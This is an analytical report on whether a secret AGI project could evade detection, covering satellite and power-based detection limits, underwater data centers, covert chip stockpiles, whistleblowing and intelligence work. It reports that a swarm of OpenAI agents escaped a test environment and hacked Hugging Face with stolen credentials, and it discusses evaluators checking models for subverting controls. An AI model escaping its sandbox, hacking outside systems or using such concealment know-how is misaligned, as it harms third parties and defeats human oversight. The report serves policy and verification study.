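Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a test by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

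A single test with four misses cannot establish the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites. A high detection rate is also less useful if the classifier wrongly flags thousands of buildings, because somebody has to check them all. But cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit around this size. A 10-megawatt data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Below about 5 megawatts, cooling towers stop being economical and operators use the same cooling equipment as other buildings.

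The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis for three sizes of site. The data center counts are based on a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and are probably too low.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Buildings with similar equipment | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size | 335 to 1,325 |
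| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But at 10 megawatts, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, millions of customers have similar demand. Utilities own the records and are unlikely to share them with foreign inspectors if their own government is running the secret project.

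Other sensors mostly help to confirm a suspicion. A training run's heavy data traffic stays inside the cluster's own network, so outsiders who monitor the internet see little of it. Instruments that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery have to be close to the site, so someone must already suspect the site before placing them there.

Using several detection methods together helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites would miss a site 30% of the time and electricity records would miss it 50% of the time, both would miss it only 15% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. They may not be independent when the builder is trying to defeat both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They call this part of their analysis very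 uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. Informants could also reveal a site.

Is a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents worth worrying about? That depends on how much training it could do. For a run that needs C operations on N H100-equivalents, the time in seconds is:

t = C / (N × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × u)

The number in the middle is the H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations per second, and u is the fraction of that peak the cluster achieves in practice. Four of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed size, which varies by agreement from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Assuming a u of 40%, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 35 hours and 10²⁵ in 15 days, but would need four years to reach 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ in less than five months. Satellite monitoring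 might therefore be the main way to enforce the loosest of these limits, but it could not enforce the strictest, since a site too small to identify in satellite images could exceed it within weeks.

### Underwater data centers

The seabed seems like an obvious place to hide a data center, and companies have already put servers there. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues examined whether a government could train a frontier model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents and whether others would notice.

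Power and cooling would not be the main difficulty, because submarine cables already carry gigawatts and the sea absorbs heat well. But a 150-megawatt cluster would need over 600 times as much power as Microsoft's underwater capsule, which used 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips. The researchers envisage 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Maintenance is the biggest obstacle to hiding a cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land often fix such faults by unplugging a component, cleaning it and plugging it back in, but nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule underwater. A government could install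 a lot of spare equipment instead, though Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays.

Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to find. Its heat would probably not produce a recognizable change at the surface, except in shallow, calm water. Ordinary satellite cameras and radar cannot detect capsules about 35 meters down, the depth of today's commercial ones. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but an underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it. That usually means entering the country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at those frequencies, so confirming what was there would probably take a closer sonar survey.

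The construction would be much easier to see. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. These ships carry tracking transponders, and satellite radar can identify ships that switch them off. Repair ships would also have to keep returning. A cable laid before anyone was watching would be harder to detect.

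Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a less likely way to evade an agreement than sites underground or in ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Technicians can reach equipment on land, and deliveries, staff and building work attract less attention there than a fleet of specialized ships. Land sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but the researchers think the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs this. They did detailed calculations only for the underwater case, so their ranking is a judgment. It seems sound, but it does not help inspectors much, because the more plausible hiding places are also far more numerous.

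### How much could China hold back before a deal?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project, imagines that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. The danger is that China might set some chips aside before the count begins. The group estimates with 80% confidence that, if China started a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute for a covert project without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

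The estimate assumes that both governments are competent and that the United States follows the scenario's policies. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because American intelligence might have strong suspicions but no proof. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

The smuggling figures suggest that the upper end is plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China despite American controls. That is about 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, assuming a total of roughly 16 million. But the chips went to many buyers, so a government would have to collect them and run them together without attracting attention. The United States would also be watching much more closely during negotiations.

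In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Its share is:

500,000 / 200,000,000 = 0.25%

About half of the world's compute goes to AI research and development in this scenario. If the covert project uses everything it has for research, the comparison becomes:

500,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.5%

The covert project has one two-hundredth of the research compute available to everyone else. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do what the others could do in one year. Progress probably isn't strictly proportional to compute. If it rose with the square root of compute, the project would need about 14 years. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why AI Futures Project expects a covert project to advance slowly.

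In absolute terms, 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot. Meta's Prometheus, the world's largest data center in February 2026, had about that capacity, and SpaceXAI was using not much more, 615,000, at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak performance, such a cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. The branch also isn't the worst case, since the group's median estimate when it published the scenario was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

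Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a cluster that cannot produce a dangerous system in 2029 may be able to do so in 2032 with the same chips. One reader of the scenario compared the cluster with the human brain, which they estimated performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 performs nearly twice as many, so by that estimate even a small covert project would have enough hardware for a large number of human-level minds. Nobody knows how to write software that efficient, but the comparison suggests that algorithms may still have a lot of room to improve.

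AI Futures Project accepts much of this. Algorithms are information, and its plan calls for publishing research openly, so any covert project would get new methods immediately. It replies that the deal should let compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress, because ideas, unlike chips, leak. If the monitored companies do improve their methods, it says, they should favor improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises, software designed around particular chips, and techniques that only help at very large scale.

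The reply works best if the aim is to keep the monitored projects ahead. It is less reassuring if a single AI system becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, because a much smaller project could still reach that level eventually. A covert project might also rediscover the methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue, although it would have little compute for the necessary experiments. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that the extra compute is "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, its owners could quickly use it for the research that the agreement had prevented.

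AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal comes after AI has begun to automate its own development, because the hidden cluster would then start with AIs that are already very capable researchers. The group thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of this size eventually. In its scenario, reliable lie detectors and better monitoring technology, which do not exist yet, are available by 2040, and AI developers are very confident that no covert project remains.

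### Hidden use of visible compute

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that don't need to hide them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies like these.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data show who owns chips, but not who uses them. Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, its own products such as search and advertising, and outside customers. Epoch AI cannot say which of these uses is the largest at the big cloud companies. Even SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is used by a competitor, Anthropic. Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it.

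Epoch AI's totals for the leading developers' own compute use combine research, training and serving customers. It suggests that much of the compute outside those developers goes to smaller language-model companies, freely downloadable models, and systems for video, biology and robotics, but it does not attempt a full breakdown.

A secret training run could easily go unnoticed in totals this large. OpenAI could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in five months with 100,000 of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents it was using at the end of 2025, or less than 6% of its fleet. Data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of maintenance and idle time, so a change of that size would not stand out. The cooling fans would also look the same from above whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a secret model.

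Checking how a company uses its chips requires access to the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and have a secure facility check it against the rules. Other proposals rely on resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, or rerunning a sample of the declared work. These methods are designed for international agreements that do not yet exist, and they depend on the operator letting someone install the equipment.

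Satellite images, permits and chip sales could therefore give outsiders a good chance of noticing an unknown project with hundreds of thousands of chips. But they would almost certainly not reveal that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had built something far better than its public models, because a known company in a known data center only has to hide what it is using the chips for.

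## Can the people involved keep it quiet?

Some of a company's employees know what its data centers are computing, which photographs of the buildings can't show. Many people therefore expect that someone would reveal a secret AGI project. Building a frontier model takes a large staff, AI researchers often change employers, and anyone who thought their company was about to transform the world would have a strong reason to tell someone.

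The community involved is fairly small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of people who matter to frontier research in the tens of thousands, or only thousands if it counts just the technical staff of the leading companies. These people also move between employers. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, where his colleagues included Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the testing organization Apollo Research. OpenAI fired all three in October 2026, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take documents, but they remember what they have seen work.

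Many of the people involved are also worried. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, counts 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

Contracts, shares and loyalty to colleagues, however, give employees reasons to keep quiet. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said of AI companies that employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), and complained that broad confidentiality agreements made this harder. About half of the signatories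 withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

### Dragonfly, Maven and Q*

Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, but in the spring of 2017 it began work on Dragonfly, a search app that would have blocked websites and search terms the Chinese government disliked. Only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees knew. The project stayed secret for about 16 months, until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, using internal documents and anonymous sources. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter asking for more openness about what they were helping to build, and a Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. Grimes's formula for leaks, even with his highest rate, puts the chance of exposure for 300 people over that time at only about 9%.

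The Pentagon publicly announced Project Maven, its effort to use AI to analyze drone footage, in 2017. Google kept quiet about its part in the project, which it took on under a contract from September 2017. In emails that later leaked, executives discussed how to keep AI out of the publicity. Employees found out and argued about the contract on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo reported it in March 2018, about six months after the work began. Nobody has published a count of how many people knew before then. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter, about a dozen resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

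OpenAI's Q* resembles secret AGI more closely, because it was a capability inside a company that was already closely watched. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him five days later. Reuters then reported that, before the firing, researchers had written to the board about a discovery they considered dangerous. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough toward AGI, although its reported achievement was solving grade-school math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told another outlet that the board never received one. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" without explaining what Q* was.

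OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the time. It is unclear how many of them knew about Q* or for how long, though it was probably months rather than years. Two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, later cited the Reuters report in a letter to Altman. By then reporters had connected Q* with new research on reasoning, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step.

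Like the older cases, these three cannot show how often such secrets survive, but they differ in what the public learned. People who read about Dragonfly or Maven knew enough to object, because they objected to the project itself. Reports about Q* gave readers only a name and a rumor, and they had to wait ten months for a product they could try.

The motives for leaking would also differ. Google's staff had not joined a search company to help with censorship or drone surveillance, but people at an AI company generally joined to build very capable AI, so few of them would be shocked that an impressive internal model existed. They would be more likely to speak out if they thought it was dangerous or that their leaders were lying about it.

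### If AI systems do most of the research

The usual argument that a secret would leak depends on a large staff, and AI could make the staff much smaller. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would write the code, run the experiments and propose the next ones. A handful of senior scientists could direct thousands of these systems. The company would still employ people to run its data centers and sell its products, but they would not need to know what the research had achieved. AI systems also don't socialize with friends from other labs or leave for a competitor. The few humans who did know would probably be leaders and senior researchers, with more money and reputation tied up in the company than anyone else.

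Scher wrote in 2026 that humans are still important in AI research at the frontier companies, though he expects this to change substantially within several years.

Even if AI systems did the research, people would have to build them first, and hundreds of employees would see the change coming. Those whose work the systems took over would know why they had less to do. Outsiders might not draw the right conclusion from a press release about layoffs, since technology companies often reorganize and lay off staff for other reasons. But several hundred former researchers could tell friends at other companies what had happened, and a firm that wanted to avoid that risk would have to keep most of them on.

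AI companies may never reorganize around a few people and many AI workers, because they change slowly and usually pay attention to what their researchers want. But a company's leaders could still give one small team a large share of the compute and leave most other jobs as they were.

A company could have a dramatic secret even if AI improves gradually, because progress that is smooth inside the company can look sudden outside it. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If its research becomes four times as fast and the release schedule stays the same, each new model will contain two years of progress at the old rate, and customers will see a few very large jumps. Some skeptics doubt that there would be much to hide. They argue that if competitors stay close behind, the best internal model will never be very far ahead of what customers can buy, and cheap models will do much of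 the same work. But competition would shrink the gap only if the competitors released their models sooner.

Skeptics also point out that if only the two or three largest companies could produce an intelligence explosion, outsiders would at least know which companies to watch. That is a good reason to doubt that a company could hide a project's existence, but it gives little reason to doubt that the company could hide how capable its systems are.

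The small-workforce argument also assumes that AI workers would be discreet, and events in the summer of 2026 count against that. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their test environment and used stolen credentials to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The hack was already public when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to US Senator Blumenthal's (2026) letter to Altman. Even if AI workers have no wish to talk to journalists, they could expose a project by attacking somebody who notices.

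### Who would believe a leak?

A project can stay secret even after an insider talks, if nobody believes them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project, said publicly that year that he thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI and unready to handle it (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Outsiders could take his departure as a sign of sincerity, but they had no way to test his claim, and it sounded much like what AI companies tell their investors.

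Bayes' rule shows why that similarity matters. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider gives a 5% chance that a company has secretly automated its research, and an employee then posts that it has. Perhaps someone would post this in 80% of the cases where it was true, but also in 40% of the cases where it was false, because people in the field exaggerate, misunderstand what they see, or want attention. The post is then only twice as likely if the claim is true, so the outsider's estimate rises from 5% to 9.5%. Suppose instead that the employee publishes a large set of internal records that would be hard to fake. If that would happen in 40% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, the estimate rises from 5% to 68%. Each false alarm makes the next claim without evidence less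 informative, because it raises the estimate of how often people make such claims when they are false.

The most persuasive records would probably be logs of an AI system doing research with little human help, together with the results, because outsiders could repeat an experiment or check a proof without trusting the person who supplied it. Internal papers describing the breakthrough would also help, as would a large amount of correspondence in which managers made plans that only made sense if the breakthrough was real. A single screenshot or message would be easy to fake and to explain away.

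Some other evidence is weaker than it looks. An employee could point to enormous new data centers, but the companies are building those anyway, mostly in public. An outsider could try to calculate whether a company had far more compute than its customers were using, but would need to know how much compute each answer takes and how many answers the company sells. The company can also reduce the compute per answer by serving a smaller model.

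Claims of actual harm are easier to believe because victims can confirm them. After the Hugging Face hack, a researcher at Anthropic resigned with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, and NPR reported that lawmakers took notice. A year earlier, the same warnings might have sounded like another prediction. But a company that used its best system only for research might do no visible harm until very late.

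Corroboration also takes time. Two OpenAI employees told executives months before the hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on August 31, and the lawmakers learned of them from *The New York Times*. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the independent testing organization METR did not publish its report until late August on a hack that the company had acknowledged in July. An intelligence explosion might take only a few months, and the public could easily spend most of that time arguing about whether it was happening.

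The 2024 letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Legal protection would make it less risky for employees to disclose documents, which make a warning credible. An anonymous claim is safer for the employee, but readers cannot judge whether its author was in a position to know.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

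Outside evaluators can solve part of the credibility problem, because they are harder to dismiss than a disgruntled employee and may see enough to confirm what an employee says. But employees have to feel able to talk to them.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine internal records about the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and on an effort to get AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable by humans. Wang helped run the program that prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. On September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI had fired all three by October 1, when *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news.

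Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that he took care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared and that board members and top executives knew about his work with other companies.

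OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, telling her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being the source for an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say they did not tell the press about their own dismissals. If that is true, the information came from someone else at or near the company.

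OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, and shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. Constantin adds that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI has not explained this publicly. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

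The disappearing messages fit either story, since people use them to hide leaks but security-conscious people use them for everything. Nobody outside the dispute has seen enough evidence to settle it, and METR declined to comment. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. A company that gives evaluators confidential material needs to set and enforce rules about who may share what. But if employees cannot tell what the rules allow, their safest course is to say as little as possible to evaluators. Evaluators would then depend on the documents and models that the company chose to show them, and would be less likely to hear about something they hadn't known to ask for. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside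 safety organizations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that the company would admit staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessment protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their training or the controls on them, including when OpenAI uses the models internally.

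NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of that promise but welcomed it because it was voluntary and the partners were credible.

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo describes this term as essential, and it may be the most useful one against secrecy. If OpenAI kept an important model from the team, Apollo could at least say that its access had been incomplete, provided it knew the model existed.

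### How foreign services find out

Foreign intelligence services have an easier task than whistleblowers, because they don't have to convince the public and can keep questioning an informant until the account makes sense. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, defines espionage as officers collecting secret information from foreign agents. These agents are the sources, such as researchers or officials who agree to pass on what they know. Klaus Fuchs did this for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. Others, like Vladimir Pasechnik, bring the information with them when they defect.

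People can also give a project away without meaning to. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, expect intelligence agencies to watch foreign AI researchers for changes in behavior that suggest they have joined a secret project. This would work best on academics, because the big AI companies already publish so little about their best methods that outsiders can learn almost nothing from a researcher's silence.

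Aarne and Petrie also expect agencies to infiltrate one another and to investigate companies that might be fronts. They draw on the history of undeclared nuclear sites, including the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. American analysts had already seen that building in satellite images, but couldn't tell what it was for until Israel supplied photographs from inside. Analysts could similarly see a secret data center without being able to tell what it was for.

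Scher asks how governments could enforce an international agreement banning some AI research. Information from people is central to his answer because research can take very little hardware. He cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could be developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Testing an idea at full scale takes much more compute, so a project to build a frontier model would eventually become easier to detect, but it could make a lot of progress first.

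He lists eight ways to find or prevent covert projects in rough order of priority, starting with whistleblowers. Governments would set up secure channels for them, pay them, and perhaps offer asylum to them and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project pays no fines, so the rewards would have to come from the countries that wanted to catch it.

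The next methods are intelligence work on organizations already under suspicion, searches for unknown ones, and interviews with researchers and officials. International inspectors could also search buildings and computers. Scher expects them to find a paper trail, since research is hard to do without writing things down. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides precedents for both interviews and inspections. Its members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no country has ever done so. Governments may be just as reluctant to accuse a powerful rival of running an AI project.

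The remaining proposals are for leaders to declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense even under orders, for governments to improve lie detection, and for police to run sting operations against people willing to join or supply such a project. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, although the CIA and NSA require them for all personnel. He thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. His ranking is an informal judgment of costs and benefits, and he says some of the methods he catalogs are not ready and others may be undesirable.

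Automating the research would make a covert project harder to detect. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they run on small computers. According to Scher, one advantage is that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors can only monitor systems they know about, and a covert project would not declare its own. Automation would also leave a foreign intelligence service with a few dozen people to try to recruit instead of several thousand, though anyone it recruited would probably know nearly everything about the project.

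## Why would a government or intelligence agency hide an AGI project?

Unlike companies, governments can classify an AGI project, fund it from secret budgets, and prosecute people who reveal it. But each reason to hide the project applies to a particular audience, and nearly every one becomes a reason for openness in some circumstances.

### Motives for secrecy

Military advantage is the motive people usually have in mind. A former cyber intelligence operator told Gladstone AI, the firm behind *America's Superintelligence Project*, that superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) will be "a weapon for all intents and purposes". A government would want to hide such a weapon from enemy armed forces, and would care more about hiding its capabilities than its existence. For example, an AI that finds flaws in an adversary's networks is much less useful once the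 adversary knows which flaws to fix. Similarly, *America's Superintelligence Project* openly discusses a national superintelligence project and names "AI-powered denial capabilities" as a key objective, but the public version redacts the description of those capabilities.

A government that wants to use AGI to deter a war has to reveal something about it, because a weapon can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The government could demonstrate the system or warn the enemy privately and still hide how the system works. Military interest in AGI is already fairly public. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026) presents a full-page article on AGI and warfare that the Chinese armed forces' newspaper printed in January 2025.

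A government that fears theft and sabotage also has reason to hide details from foreign intelligence services, such as where the computers are, who works on them and how the models learn. National security professionals described to Gladstone how such an attack might happen. An American company gets close to superintelligence, Chinese intelligence notices and copies what it needs, and then it quietly sabotages the American work while Chinese firms finish the job. If the professionals are right, even looking close to success is dangerous. But secrecy doesn't help much if the spies are already inside, and a government that admits a site exists can guard it more heavily, as the United States does at Los Alamos.

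A government may also want to avoid provoking a rival. If Beijing learned that Washington was close to AGI, it might spend much more on its own program or try to stop the American one by force. To prevent this, Washington would have to hide the project from China's leaders until it was finished or too well protected to stop. But leaders who suspect a hidden program may assume the worst, as Soviet officials did about American biological weapons. If a project is less advanced than rivals fear, the government would do better to prove that to them.

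Evading a treaty is a hypothetical motive so far, because no treaty limits AGI development. A violator would have to deceive inspectors, foreign intelligence services and probably most of its own officials. AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hold back before a deal concerns this situation. The violator could hardly reveal the project without admitting the violation, although a new leader might confess to a predecessor's violation, and a government whose project had succeeded might announce it to dictate terms. A government that complies has an interest in openness, because it gains only if others believe it is complying.

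A government may also hide a project from its own citizens. Officials told most of Congress nothing about the Manhattan Project, partly to protect its funding. Voters who think the technology is dangerous, companies whose chips the government wanted, and legislators who insisted on a say in who would control it might all oppose an AGI project. A former Pentagon technology official told Gladstone that if legislators knew how compromised one AI company might be, "there would be a significant appetite to shut this all down". He meant moving the most sensitive work out of the companies, not ending it.

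This last kind of secrecy is hard to maintain once the government needs a large appropriation or wants credit for the project. The Apollo program was public from the start because much of its purpose was prestige. A government that thought AGI would impress voters and allies might announce it early, perhaps before it was sure it had succeeded.

### What a national project would take

The most cited American proposal for an AGI project does not call for secrecy. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, part of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It recommends that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign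 multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommends that the defense secretary give AI equipment a "DX Rating", which would put the project's orders ahead of others.

It would be hard to fund the project or prioritize its orders quietly, because Congress would have to pass the funding and suppliers would have to know which orders came first. The commission seems to have chosen the Manhattan Project as a model of urgency and scale.

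Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what an effort on that scale could build. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP a year, which would be about $122 billion today. Apollo peaked at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Their calculation uses the Apollo figure:

Training compute = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

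In this estimate, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at first, and 30% more each year. The training run lasts 100 days and achieves 40% of the chips' peak rate. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed, which brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. If the government spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did, the total would be half as large, about 6 × 10²⁸.

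Berg and Ho's second method projects the growth of Nvidia's sales and supposes that one project takes over most of the AI hardware in the United States. That gives about 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They conclude that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that more money can't shorten the smaller test runs needed first.

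They leave open how secret the project would be, but on their figures nobody could hide all of it. Its 27 million H100-equivalents would exceed the world's total AI computing capacity in March 2026, which was 20.2 million. Running them at a single site would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. That is over 700 times the power at which satellites can reliably pick out a data center. The government would also have to take over chips that companies were already using, and those companies' customers would notice.

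A government could still hide the results of an AGI project. Berg and Ho calculate that just combining existing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Officials could take over well-known data centers, announce that they had done so, and classify everything about the models. The public would then know that the project existed but have very little idea how far it had got.

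Securing the project would take longer than funding it. Gladstone spent a year studying the problem and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center builders. It concluded that a national project would need a new data center with security designed in from the start. In April 2025 it warned that construction of a fully secure, gigawatt-scale site might have to begin within months.

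Much of the difficulty is in the supply chain. Chinese manufacturers make key data center components, many of which they could alter for spying or sabotage, and Taiwan does most of the chip fabrication and packaging. Moving production to the United States would take years. Staffing is just as difficult. Gladstone considers the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies a serious risk, and says that Beijing also uses family and financial ties to recruit American citizens. A project that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the people it needed. Gladstone also wants the project to work with counterintelligence officers who disrupt rival projects, and to have a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use a superintelligence unchecked.

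Some of these precautions would make the project more conspicuous, so a government may have to choose between hiding it well and protecting it well. A new gigawatt site with new suppliers and freshly vetted staff would be harder to steal from than a classified team inside an existing company, but analysts could spot it much more easily.

### What is publicly known about state programs

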